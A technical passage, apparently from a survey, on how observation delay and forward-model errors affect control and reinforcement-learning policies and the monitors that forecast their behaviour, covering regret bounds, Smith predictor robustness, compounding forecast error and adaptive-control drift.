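A warning helps only if some available action can still prevent the harm. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, give an example in which one extra step of delay makes an observation arrive too late to use. The system starts at random in one of two states and stays there. The agent has one chance to earn a reward, at step d + 1, by choosing the action that fits the state. With an observation delay of d steps, it learns the state just in time and loses nothing. With a delay of d + 1 steps, it has to guess and misses the reward half the time.

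Disturbances make the deadline harder to meet because the monitor has to decide before they occur. Suppose that a correction takes ten steps, that a = 1, and that harm occurs if x is above 6σ ten steps from now. The forecast error then has a standard deviation of 3.16σ. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the chance of harm is 3 percent when the forecast is 0 and 17 percent when it is 3σ. An exact model gives these probabilities correctly, but it can't predict which runs will end in harm. When a disturbance after the point of no return causes the harm, no monitor could have given a useful warning.

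### What delay costs the best possible policy

For systems with finitely many states and actions and runs of fixed length, Chen and colleagues compare the best policy that sees the present state with the best policy that sees it late. Their bound on the loss from delay has two parts at each step. One is the extra reward the agent could earn by seeing the present state before it acts. If two states are equally likely and each needs a different action to earn a reward of 1, seeing the state raises the expected reward by 0.5. The other part measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach. Both parts are zero if the system is deterministic, because the agent can then compute the present state exactly.

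Liotet and colleagues connect the loss to the disturbance floor. Let s be the average standard deviation of the present state, given what the agent knows. They take a policy that works well without delay and average its actions over the possible present states. The resulting policy loses at most

2 × L_Q × L_π × s / (1 − γ).

L_Q limits how fast the long-run reward can change with the action, and L_π limits how fast the original policy's action can change with the state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The result assumes that the system's transitions and rewards also change smoothly.

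They also construct a system in which every delayed policy loses at least 0.8 × L_Q × L_π × s / (1 − γ), so no general bound of this form could be more than 2.5 times tighter. Liotet's thesis describes that system as a random walk that the agent tries to cancel. It is the a = 1 case in the table, so quadrupling the delay doubles the loss.

A policy that reacts less sharply therefore loses less reward to delay, though it may also earn less when there is no delay. The smoothness assumption also matters. In Chen and colleagues' example, one extra step of delay halves the reward because it all depends on a single choice between two actions. When a slightly wrong action reduces the reward only slightly, the loss rises gradually with delay.

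Without the smoothness assumption, guarantees can be too weak to use. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2020), in *Blind Decision Making*, study a policy that picks the action with the highest expected value over the possible present states. They prove that it loses at most

R × (1 − 1/A) / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward per step and A is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.9, that is 50R, but even a perfect policy can't earn more than 10R in total. The guarantee is true at any length of delay, but in this case it doesn't rule out earning nothing.

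### What delay costs a learner

Those results describe a policy that already knows the system. A learner also loses reward while it explores. Chen and colleagues measure this by regret, the total reward a learner misses over K runs compared with the best policy that faces the same delay. They assume that

- the system has S states and A actions, and each run lasts H steps;
- observations arrive in order, at most one new one per step;
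- the delay may depend on the current state and action, but is otherwise independent of what the system does next;
- the learner receives all missing observations at the end of each run.

Let D be the longest delay plus one, so that D = 1 means no delay. For delays shorter than a run, and leaving out logarithms and a term that stops mattering in long training, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

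D^(5/2) × √(H³SAK).

Regret grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero as training continues. The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay, but the regret doesn't, because the algorithm learns only one-step transitions and combines them, as a forward model does. Agarwal and Aggarwal cite an earlier analysis in which regret grew as A^(d/2) for a delay of d steps. With four actions and a delay of 20, A^(d/2) is about a million and D^(5/2) is about 2,000.

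Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a constant delay, no algorithm can avoid regret of order H × √(DSAK) on every system. If D becomes four times as large, this lower bound implies that a learner needs about 4 times as many runs to reach the same average loss, while the upper bound guarantees this only with about 1,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues suspect that the lower bound is too low.

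These figures measure experience and exclude computing time. Finding the best delayed policy is NP-hard even when the system is fully known, so no known method is fast in every case. The planning step in Chen and colleagues' algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the delay, but some fast methods exist for nearly deterministic systems.

### Conditions to check

Before relying on a forecast, even from an exact model, an engineer can check that

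- the system can tolerate a disturbance at full size until the first correction arrives;
- the disturbances that build up during the delay are small compared with the safety margin;
- if the system is unstable, the sensor error multiplied by e^(pτ) is still acceptable;
- the warning comes before the point of no return, at a time when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to act on;
- if the policy still has to learn, there are enough runs for it to do so under the delay.

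## What happens when the forward model is wrong?

A forecast is worth using only if it is more accurate than the old reading it replaces. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = 0.95·x(t), with no disturbances and no pending actions, and the newest reading, taken ten steps ago, was 10. The present state is then 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6.0.

| Estimate of the present state | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
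| Old reading | 10 | 4.0 |
| Model with decay factor 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Model with decay factor 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.7 |

The real system loses 5 percent per step. The model with a factor of 0.9 loses 10 percent but still removes more than a third of the error. Using the model with a factor of 0.7 is worse than using no forecast.

If the true factor is a, the model's factor is b and the delay is d, the forecast wins when

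|b^d − a^d| < |1 − a^d|.

For the forecast to beat the old reading at a delay of ten steps, b has to be between about 0.85 and 1. At a delay of one step, b has to be between 0.9 and 1, so the 0.9 model would only tie. At delays of 14 steps or more, the state has lost more than half its value, so even a model that always predicts zero beats the old reading. Longer delays therefore make the old reading easier to beat, but a forecast that beats it may still be bad. A model with b above 1 predicts growth when the state is decaying, so it does worse than the old reading at every delay. Random disturbances add the same amount to both mean squared errors, so they don't change the comparison.

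Pending actions often make up most of the forecast. In the worked example, using the machine's old position as the forecast leaves out every push that has not yet taken effect, so the error is the total of those pushes. If the model multiplies each push by m when the true effect is 1, its forecast errs by |m − 1| times that total. This error is smaller when m is between 0 and 2, so a model that has the right direction and less than twice the right strength is better than none.

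This test covers a single estimate. A controller acts on its estimates, and its actions change what it measures later, so forecasts that usually pass the test can still make the loop unstable. Suppose the machine's controller has a gain of 1. With an exact model, it sends one push of 10, and the position x reaches 10 at step 4 and stays there. If the assumed delay is one step too short, the controller counts only the latest two of the three pending pushes. At step 3 it no longer counts the first push, which hasn't arrived yet, so it sends another push of 10. The position reaches 20 at step 7, 0 at step 11 and −10 at step 14, and the swings keep growing.

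At a gain of 0.5, the same mistake makes x peak at 12.4 before it settles. The loop stays stable up to a gain of about 0.68, whether the assumed delay is one step too short or one step too long.

### How mismatch gets back into the Smith predictor

With an exact model, the Smith predictor removes the delay from the denominator that decides whether the loop is stable. Wafi also derives what happens with an inexact one. Let G and T describe the model and its assumed delay, and let G′ and T′ describe the real system. The model error is

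E = G′T′ − GT.

The measured output is now G′T′U, so the corrected feedback becomes

G′T′U − GTU + GU = (G + E)U.

The controller therefore acts as if it were controlling a delay-free system G with E added to it. Solving for U as before gives the denominator

1 + KG + KE = (1 + KG)(1 + KS₀E), where S₀ = 1/(1 + KG).

The factor 1 + KG belongs to the delay-free loop that the engineer designed. The factor 1 + KS₀E equals 1 if the model is exact. Otherwise it contains both the real and the assumed delay and can make a well-designed loop oscillate.

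KS₀E describes a round trip. A change in the action passes through the model error, returns in the feedback, and changes the next action by KS₀E times the original amount. If that multiple is smaller than 1 in size at every frequency, each trip leaves less than the one before, and the disturbance dies out. This condition is the small-gain test:

|KS₀E| < 1 at every frequency.

Let Φ = KG/(1 + KG) be the delay-free design's response to its target. If the model has the right delay but the real system is stronger or weaker by a fraction δ, the condition becomes |Φδ| < 1. If |Φ| never exceeds 1, any strength error below 100 percent satisfies this condition, and if |Φ| peaks at 2, the limit is 50 percent.

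If only the delay is wrong, by h seconds, the condition at frequency ω is

|Φ| × 2|sin(ωh/2)| < 1.

The delay error hardly matters for slow oscillations, because the sine is close to zero. The sine can reach 1 for fast oscillations, so the loop has to respond to them at less than half strength to be certain of passing.

### Faster tuning leaves less room

Because 2|sin(ωh/2)| is never larger than ωh, Wafi obtains a simpler bound on the delay error:

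h × (peak of ω|Φ|) < 1.

Suppose the delay-free design approaches its target exponentially with time constant λ, so that Φ = 1/(λs + 1). The peak of ω|Φ| is then 1/λ, and the bound becomes h < λ. Wafi's simulated system has a time constant of about 156 seconds. A controller that gives the closed loop the same time constant can tolerate an error of up to about 156 seconds in the assumed delay. If the loop is made five times faster, the guaranteed margin falls to about 31 seconds.

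The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. For the same Φ, applying the small-gain test directly allows delay errors up to about 1.48λ. If the model assumes no delay, the exact limit is (π/2)λ, or about 1.57λ. The small-gain limit is lower because the test ignores the timing of the returning signal, which may make the signal cancel the disturbance.

Less conservative tests require more computation. *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023) maps the combinations of delay and delay error for which a particular Smith predictor is stable. For delays that vary around an assumed value, *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) replaces the small-gain estimate with a less conservative matrix inequality that a computer can check.

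The trade-off between speed and tolerance also holds for heating a material with a moving boundary between solid and liquid. *Delay Compensated Control of the Stefan Problem and Robustness to Delay Mismatch* (2019) proves that a low enough gain keeps the predictor loop stable in this system when the assumed delay is too long or too short. For any given gain, the loop is also stable if the delay error is small enough.

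Wafi's test also requires both the real system and the model to be stable without control. This rules out the hidden instability that the formula alone can miss. In Wafi's simulations, unstable systems followed their targets with the predictor, but a run of limited length can't prove stability. Unstable systems are also subject to the e^(pτ) limit on sensor errors, even with an exact model.

Linear predictor feedback forecasts from the measured state and the pending actions, and it does not require a stable system. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) assumes only that the control law would stabilise the system if there were no delay. The loop then stays stable as long as the real delay remains close enough to the assumed one, however fast the real delay varies.

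### Compounding error

A model that predicts one step at a time also adds to its own earlier mistakes. Let ε be the largest error it makes in one step from a correct state. Let L be the largest factor by which the real system can stretch the distance between two states in one step. If the forecast is off by e after some number of steps, the next step stretches that error to at most L·e and adds at most ε:

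next error ≤ L·e + ε.

Starting from a correct reading, the limit is ε after one step, (1 + L)ε after two and (1 + L + L²)ε after three. After Δ steps, the sum of this series is

error ≤ ε × (1 − L^Δ)/(1 − L).

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* proves the same formula for forecasts that are probability distributions. It measures their distance by how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. These are the limits for ε = 0.01:

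| Delay in steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 1.28 | about 20,000 |

With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, because at that level the system shrinks old errors as fast as the model adds new ones. With L = 1.1, the error grows exponentially. More training can lower ε, the model's one-step error, but it can't change L, which is a property of the system. With L = 1.1, ε would have to be ten thousand times smaller to limit the error at 128 steps to 2.0.

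The formula gives a worst case, in which every error points the same way and the system multiplies it by the full factor each time. A bound of 20,000 is far larger than any error a walking robot's joint could have, so the guarantee is useless at that point, though the actual forecast may be much better. The paper also converts the state error into lost reward, which is at most the loss with an exact belief plus L_V times the forecast error, where L_V limits how fast the long-run reward changes with the state.

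Planning can make the damage worse, because an optimiser tends to choose the plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0 and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 2.5. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this failure and several partial remedies:

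- predicting a compact internal state instead of raw images;
- comparing several models and distrusting plans on which they disagree;
- looking less far ahead;
- correcting the forecast often with new observations.

According to the paper, none of them eliminates the problem. A delay also limits the last two, because the controller has to forecast at least as far as the delay and the newest observation is always out of date by the length of the delay.

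### Predicting all the missing steps at once

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* uses a transformer to forecast states directly instead of chaining step-by-step predictions. The transformer also uses the rewards received since the last observed state. The study trained it on recordings of random, average and expert behaviour, then kept it fixed while a policy learned from its forecasts. As the delay grew, its prediction error rose much less than that of the earlier belief methods.

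On the two-legged walker, the direct forecast clearly led from 32 steps on. The results for the study's other two main robots are below, on the same scale, where a score of 1 matches performance without delay. Each column gives the best score for one kind of method.

| Robot | Delay | Direct forecast | Step-by-step forecast | Augmented state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
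| Two-legged runner | 32 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Two-legged runner | 128 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| One-legged hopper | 8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| One-legged hopper | 32 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| One-legged hopper | 128 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The paper also gives results for delays of 16 and 64 steps, for a total of 15 combinations of robot and delay. The direct forecast performed best in 7 of them. With delays of 8 and 16 steps, an augmentation method beat it on all three robots, by 0.01 to 0.18. A short list of pending actions is easy to learn from and contains no forecast errors.

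At 128 steps the direct forecast performed best on every robot. Its score on the hopper was still low, which the disturbance floor can't explain because the standard simulation has no random disturbances. In a separate test with occasional noise, the hopper's score at 128 steps was 0.13.

The step-by-step methods did far better on some other tasks. With a delay of 32 steps, one of them scored 0.92 on a simulated arm that pushes an object and 0.82 on an arm that reaches for a target, compared with 1.04 and 0.93 for the direct forecast. This is plausibly because forecast errors grow slowly for an arm but quickly for a hopper, which is always close to falling. But the study doesn't measure L, and the same step-by-step method scored only 0.25 on a swimming robot, where the direct forecast scored 1.01.

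Avoiding the chain may not explain all of the improvement. The study's policy also learns from rewards over eight steps at a time. When it learned from one step at a time, its scores at a delay of 128 steps fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.40 on the runner and from 0.20 to 0.16 on the hopper, so the forecast matters more than this training method. D-SAC, an earlier method that also uses a transformer, takes about 4 milliseconds at every delay, as the direct forecast does, which suggests that it doesn't predict step by step when it runs either. But it never scored above 0.16 on the three main robots at a fixed delay, so the design and training of the network probably matter as well.

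At short delays, the direct forecast is slower to compute than a step-by-step one. Their computation times are nearly equal at 32 steps, where the faster step-by-step method takes 3.9 milliseconds.

Keeping the forecaster fixed also has a drawback. In the study, when the forecaster kept learning alongside the policy, the score at 32 steps rose from 0.64 to 0.96 on the walker and from 0.68 to 0.84 on the hopper, but fell from 0.42 to 0.39 on the runner.

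### What the direct forecast's guarantee assumes

The theory behind the direct forecast has a gap. The proof assumes that all its predictions, from the first missing step to the last, have an error of at most some number ε_direct. The guarantee for the direct method is then better than the one for the step-by-step method if

ε_direct ≤ ε × (1 − L^Δ)/(1 − L).

The proof doesn't guarantee that ε_direct stays small as the delay grows. It is the largest error over all the missing steps, so it may well be larger for a network that has to predict 128 steps than for one that predicts 8. The condition held in the paper's experiments, but the paper doesn't establish how much data a network needs to meet it.

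The condition is stricter for some systems than for others. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the direct forecast's error at 128 steps has to be below 20,000, which rules out almost nothing. With L = 0.9, the error has to be below 0.1 at any delay, and a good one-step model may be the better choice. The condition also compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, and the method with the smaller upper limit can still have the larger error.

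Network size also affects ε_direct. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trained transformers of several sizes on a hopper with a 16-step delay. The small ones took longer to fit the recordings and still predicted less accurately than a ten-layer network.

### An error threshold for learned predictors

A direct forecast can also go wrong through the control loop, as the Smith predictor can. Some proofs give a stability condition for neural operators, the networks that replace the slow numerical predictor of a nonlinear machine. They define ε as the largest gap between the network's forecast and the exact one, over all states and action histories in a chosen region.

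Bajraktari, Bhan and colleagues (2025), in *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators*, prove such a result for machines with m inputs, each with its own known delay. Let the size of a deviation be the distance of the state from its target plus the largest pending value of each input. If ε is below a threshold ε*, and the machine starts close enough to its target, then

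size at time t ≤ β(initial size, t) + α(mε).

The term β fades with time and α(mε) doesn't. A larger ε therefore leaves the machine further from its target, and it also shrinks the region from which the machine can safely start. The threshold is

ε* = α⁻¹(B)/m,

where B is the size of the region that the network has learned and α⁻¹ reverses α. Each extra input therefore tightens the requirement. A larger region raises the threshold, but the network then has to be accurate over more situations.

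An engineer can't easily use this as a safety check. The proof shows that a suitable function α exists but doesn't give its values for a particular machine. Bajraktari and colleagues don't estimate ε and suggest using the network's test error. But test error is usually an average over samples, and the theorem requires the worst-case error. They also write that the system becomes unstable above the threshold ε*, but the theorem only guarantees stability below it and doesn't establish what happens above it.

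The simulation was well inside the safe range. It modelled a wheeled robot with a steering delay of 0.25 seconds and a drive delay of 0.6 seconds, and two types of network learned from 200,000 examples. In 25 new runs, the total deviation from the target was 5.14 with one network, 4.87 with the other, and 5.13 with the numerical predictor. The network with the lower deviation had about ten times the test error of the other, so further accuracy made no visible difference at errors of around one millionth.

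### Adapting to an unknown delay

A controller whose model has the wrong delay can try to learn the right one. Wafi analyses the simplest method, which is to run the model on a record of past actions and outputs with different delays and keep the delay that fits best. A gradient search that starts close enough to the true delay will find it if the rest of the model is exact and the record contains enough variation. If the action never changed and the output had settled, every delay would fit equally well.

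With sensor noise or a wrong decay factor, the best-fitting delay may not be the true one. The result also applies only to a fixed record. When a running controller updates its assumed delay, its actions change, which changes the data for the next update. Wafi's proof doesn't show that such a loop is stable.

*Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (Bhan, Krstic and Shi, 2025) proves stability for a control loop that updates its estimate of the delay as it runs and uses a neural operator for the forecast. The delay is constant, and the engineer knows only the range it lies in. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the controller can measure the inputs that have been sent but have not yet taken effect.

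If the controller knows the pending inputs, the delay estimate affects how far ahead it predicts. For any starting region within the theorem's limits, an accurate enough network keeps the state close to its target. The bound on the distance from the target grows with ε and with the width of the range assumed for the delay, so even a rough measurement of the delay beforehand can tighten the bound.

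If the controller can't measure the pending inputs, it must reconstruct them from its own record and the estimated delay. An error in the estimated delay then also puts every pending input in the wrong place. The guarantee holds only if the system starts near its target and the delay estimate is already close. According to the paper, the error threshold in this case may be too small for any real network to meet.

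The measured case is a simulation of two interacting proteins in a cell. The controller adds one of them through a pipe, and a sensor along the pipe measures how much is on its way. The true delay was 1 and the first estimate was 2. With the best network, the concentration of the second protein settled at 5.39 instead of 5.25, an error of 2.6 percent. A network whose training had stopped early left the system further from its target.

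For the unmeasured case, Bhan and colleagues simulated a chemostat, a tank in which microbes grow while nutrients flow through. Without delay compensation, the concentrations kept oscillating. The task required a larger network and 100,000 training examples, compared with 5,000 for the proteins. Only one of the network types they tried stabilised the tank, and its test error was about a tenth of the others'. They expect another type could also work with extensive tuning.

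## How does a learned policy change the benefit of prediction?

A controller can forecast across the delay using only the actions it has already sent. A monitor that forecasts further ahead must predict the policy's future actions as well as the system's behavior.

Suppose a deviation x grows by 5 percent per step if nobody corrects it, and the policy subtracts 0.15 times the current deviation at each step. Then

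x(t+1) = (1.05 − 0.15) × x(t) = 0.90 × x(t).

After ten steps, the deviation has shrunk to 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35, of its starting value. Suppose an engineer then retrains the policy, and the new version subtracts only 0.02. The factor becomes 1.03, and in ten steps the deviation grows to 1.34 times its starting value. A monitor that assumes the old policy still forecasts 0.35. Improving its model of the system would not help, because that model is already exact.

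The policy also affects the uncertainty of a forecast. If each step adds a random disturbance with standard deviation σ, a ten-step forecast has an error of about 4.0σ with no policy and 2.1σ with the original one. A policy that reliably corrects deviations therefore makes an unstable system easier to predict. With the retrained policy the error is 3.6σ, so the outdated monitor gives the wrong margin of error as well as the wrong outcome.

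### Missing physics, policies and reactions

A forecast can leave out some of the physics, how the policy will act, or how people and other agents will react to the policy. The table gives an example of each omission for a monitor that always forecasts 0.35.

| What the monitor leaves out | Real factor per step | Deviation after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Physics: a sticking valve loses a third of each correction | 0.95 | 0.60 |
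| Reactions: other people undo two-thirds of each correction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Policy: an update cuts the correction to 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.34 |

Real valve friction is less regular than this. In the valve model that Wafi uses, the valve stays still until the command differs from its position by more than a threshold, then moves but stops slightly short of the command. For example, if the threshold is 3, the shortfall is 1 and the valve is at 50, a command of 52 does nothing and a command of 54 moves the valve to 53. A policy that only makes small corrections around 50 never moves the valve, while one that makes large corrections moves it almost as far as commanded. A model without friction may therefore work well with one policy and badly with another on the same valve.

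Reactions can take longer to appear. If a self-driving car starts to brake earlier for merging traffic, other drivers may learn to cut in front of it. Recordings from before the change can't contain this behaviour, and a forecast that was right in the first week may be wrong a month later.

A log of the actions helps find the cause of a wrong prediction. If the policy's actions differ from the predicted ones in the same states, the monitor has the wrong policy. In the example, a single correction of 0.02 instead of 0.15 reveals the update. If the actions match but the state still differs from the prediction, the monitor's model is missing some of the physics or other people's reactions. An engineer can tell which by running the policy where nobody can react, such as on a closed track.

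### Predicting the policy's next actions

A monitor with a copy of the policy can run it inside a forward model and observe what it does. Some policies also compute a plan before they act, and the monitor can read the plan instead. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares the two approaches on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

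The experiment used four trained agents. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan by trying out moves in a learned world model. A third, DRC, has no explicit planning procedure but behaves in some ways as if it planned, and the fourth, IMPALA, does not plan. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

After training on 50,000 recorded steps, the network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40 percent of the time from the current state and action alone, and 87 percent of the time when it also received MuZero's plan. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

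For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also simulated the policy for five steps in a learned world model. These predictions were even better than those from the other agents' plans, because the world model was almost identical to the game.

They then made the world model less accurate in three separate tests, by shrinking its network, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, or displaying the player up to one step from its true position. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than when they were based on simulation. An agent may carry out a plan even if the plan represents the future inaccurately. But a policy simulated in a poor world model receives inputs unlike any in its training, and may then act differently than it would in the real environment.

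In another test, the network had to predict an outcome rather than an action, namely whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. With the degraded world models, neither approach was consistently better. Even with the good model, the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the tile had no effect on the reward and the agents could ignore it. A monitor that relies on a policy's internal activations could likewise miss a harmful side effect that doesn't affect the reward.

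The study covers one game, a horizon of five steps and policies that did not change after training. Its prediction networks learned from recordings of a particular policy, so they might need new recordings if that policy is updated. Direct simulation needs no new recordings if the monitor always runs the current version. In the opening example, it would give a factor of 1.03 as soon as the new policy was installed.

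More recent work builds the forecast into the policy. The robot policy in *JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) outputs a series of actions and predicts the features of the camera image 0.2 seconds later. In simulation, the robot carries out eight actions over 0.4 seconds before the policy chooses new ones. A monitor therefore knows up to 0.4 seconds of upcoming actions and has to predict only the ones after that.

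### How training finds the model's errors

Suppose an engineer records a robot running at speeds up to 8 and fits a model in which the reward equals the speed. The model is accurate for speeds up to 10, but above 10 the real robot falls over and gets no reward. A policy that can choose any speed up to 15 is trained in this model and learns to run at 15. The model predicts a reward of 15 and the robot gets 0, although the model has no error on any of the recordings.

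Training a policy to increase predicted reward favours actions the model overrates, as planning does. The policy also learns the mistake and repeats it in every run. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this "model exploitation" and says it helps explain why more accurate predictions don't always produce better policies.

*WoVR* (2026) addresses this problem in robot policies that train on generated video. Errors build up over a long simulated run until the video may show a success where the real robot would have failed, and training then rewards the policy for that false success. WoVR starts its simulated runs near critical moments, such as when the robot touches an object, so errors have fewer steps to build up. The overview *Physical AI* (2026) describes an earlier method, MBPO, that also uses short simulated runs, starting from real states. Short runs limit how far ahead training can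 trace the consequences of an action.

Another remedy is to keep updating the model. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. The World-VLA-Loop method therefore adds runs of the updated policy to the model's training data. A monitor's forward model needs such runs for the same reason, though the monitor's interventions can cut them short.

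Exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, and found small differences across three trained versions with ten test runs each. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step were probably responsible.

### Policies that learn while they run

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters as it works, so its policy can change at every step. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, gives an example in which such a controller fails although its model fits all past data perfectly. The model is

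y(t+1) = u(t) − 2y(t) × b(y(t) − θ),

where y is the output and u the action. The function b is 1 when y equals θ and falls to 0 when they are at least 0.25 apart. The true θ is 0, the output starts at 1 and the target is 0.

1. The controller estimates that θ is 1. Its model then predicts −2 if it does nothing, so it sends u = 2 to compensate.
2. With the true θ, the extra term is zero at y = 1. The output therefore goes to 2.
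3. The controller changes its estimate to 2. This fits the first step exactly, because 1 and 2 are more than 0.25 apart. It sends u = 4, and the output goes to 4.

The output keeps doubling. Each new estimate fits all the earlier steps and is wrong only at the state the system is in now.

The example works only if the estimate chosen at every step is an unlucky one, since the true θ would fit the data equally well. The estimates must also be unbounded. If θ has to lie between −10 and 10, the output reaches 16, where no permitted estimate gives an extra term. The controller then sends 0 and the output returns to the target. Li proves a more general result for parameters within known bounds. Under further conditions on the system and the noise, the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise. Small unmodelled dynamics leave the loop stable but can add a lasting error.

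The best-known warning about unmodelled dynamics in adaptive control is older. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a system with a slow part that the controller was designed for and a fast part that it was not. The controller adjusted two gains, one for its response to the target and one for its response to the output. Each gain changed in proportion to

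signal × tracking error.

If the signal and the error oscillate at the same frequency, with amplitudes c and a and a phase difference φ, their product averages ½ × a × c × cos φ. Unless they are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, this average isn't zero and the gain drifts.

In one simulation, the target was constant and a small oscillating disturbance affected the measured output. The output settled into a steady oscillation, but the feedback gain kept drifting for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable. For most of that time, monitoring the gain could have revealed the drift while the output showed no cause for alarm. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance would quadruple the time to failure but not prevent it.

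The same system could also fail quickly. When its target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the loop became unstable within 20 seconds, because the system's response lagged by half a cycle and its corrections added to the error. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not have this effect.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the algorithms could not be used in practice because a physical system would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, which has the same title, they more cautiously called instability likely if engineers used the algorithms as published, and recommended a stable backup controller.

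In a commentary printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, attributed the drift to uninformative data. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one gain. If the controller adjusts two, many pairs fit equally well, and disturbances can push the gains from one pair to another. A slow and sufficiently strong oscillation in the target would determine both. Where engineers can't choose the target, Åström suggested adding a test signal or pausing the adaptation when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals can help, but warned that these signals must be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the destabilising effects. Rohrs, Stein and Åström later wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

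Later replies limited the gains. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) uses a projection algorithm, which keeps the adjusted parameters within preset bounds. For systems whose modelled part has a single state variable, it proves that the signals then stay bounded under a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the 1985 example. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) treats linear systems whose whole state is measurable. These results rule out runaway growth but don't guarantee good control, because bounded signals can still be far from their target.

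A neural policy with fixed weights can't drift this way during a run. But if its developers repeatedly retrain it on data from its own deployment, they create a slower version of the same loop.

### Why aggressive policies leave less room for error

When a monitor simulates the policy, an error in the predicted state also causes an error in the predicted action. Let L_x and L_u limit how much the next state changes with the present state and with the action. As before, L_π limits how much the policy's action changes with the state. An existing forecast error can then grow in each step by a factor of up to

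L_x + L_u × L_π.

Suppose L_x is 1 and L_u is 0.1. If L_π is 1, the error grows by a factor of at most 1.1 per step, or 2.6 over ten steps. If L_π is 5, the limits are 1.5 per step and 58 over ten steps. These are worst cases, and a good policy can shrink errors by pushing different states towards the same target, as the 0.90 policy does. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the error in total reward that results from model errors. The bound is tighter when the learned dynamics, the reward model and the policy all respond less sharply to changes in their inputs.

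An aggressive policy also depends more on the strength of its actions being what the designer expected. In the opening example, let the policy subtract g times the deviation, and let the real effect be m times the expected one. The deviation shrinks only if 1.05 − g × m lies between −1 and 1. If each correction uses a reading that is one step old, g × m must instead lie between 0.05 and 1. These are the values of m for which the loop is stable:

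| Policy | No delay | One step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, g = 0.15 | 0.33 to 13.7 | 0.33 to 6.7 |
| Aggressive, g = 1.05 | 0.05 to 1.95 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

The aggressive policy removes the whole deviation in one step when there is no delay and the model is exact. One step of uncorrected delay makes it unstable, even if its actions have exactly the expected strength. Its advantage is that it still works if the actuator is very weak.

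Wafi gives a condition under which a policy with a limited L_π is stable at any constant delay. For a system with one state variable that follows

rate of change of x = −a × x + b × (action chosen from the delayed x),

with a and b positive, the condition reduces to b × L_π < a. The policy's correction is then always weaker than the system's own tendency to return to rest, so a late correction can't build up growing swings. In Wafi's simulated system, a is 1/156.46 and b is 3.8163/156.46, so L_π has to be below about 0.26.

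This guarantee limits performance, because a policy of this kind that acts only on the current deviation removes less than half of a constant disturbance. The condition also requires the system to be stable without control, so it can't cover a policy that has to stabilise an unstable system.

### A neural policy trained without delay

Wafi tested a neural policy on delays that were absent from its training. The policy first learned to control the simulated system with the sticking valve. Wafi then fixed its weights and ran it with delays from 5 to 300 seconds, alongside two conventional controllers. A second version of the system, which the policy had not trained on, was unstable without control.

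Without a Smith predictor, the neural policy controlled the stable system successfully at delays below about 20 seconds and did worse at longer ones. The conventional controllers also deteriorated, and some responses diverged at 300 seconds. At a delay of 10 seconds, the neural policy already performed worse on the unstable system than on the stable one.

With the predictor, the controllers tracked their targets on the unstable system about equally well across the tested delays. A policy trained without delay could therefore work at delays where it would otherwise have failed. The comparison relies on plotted responses for particular controller settings, so 20 seconds is not a general limit for neural policies.

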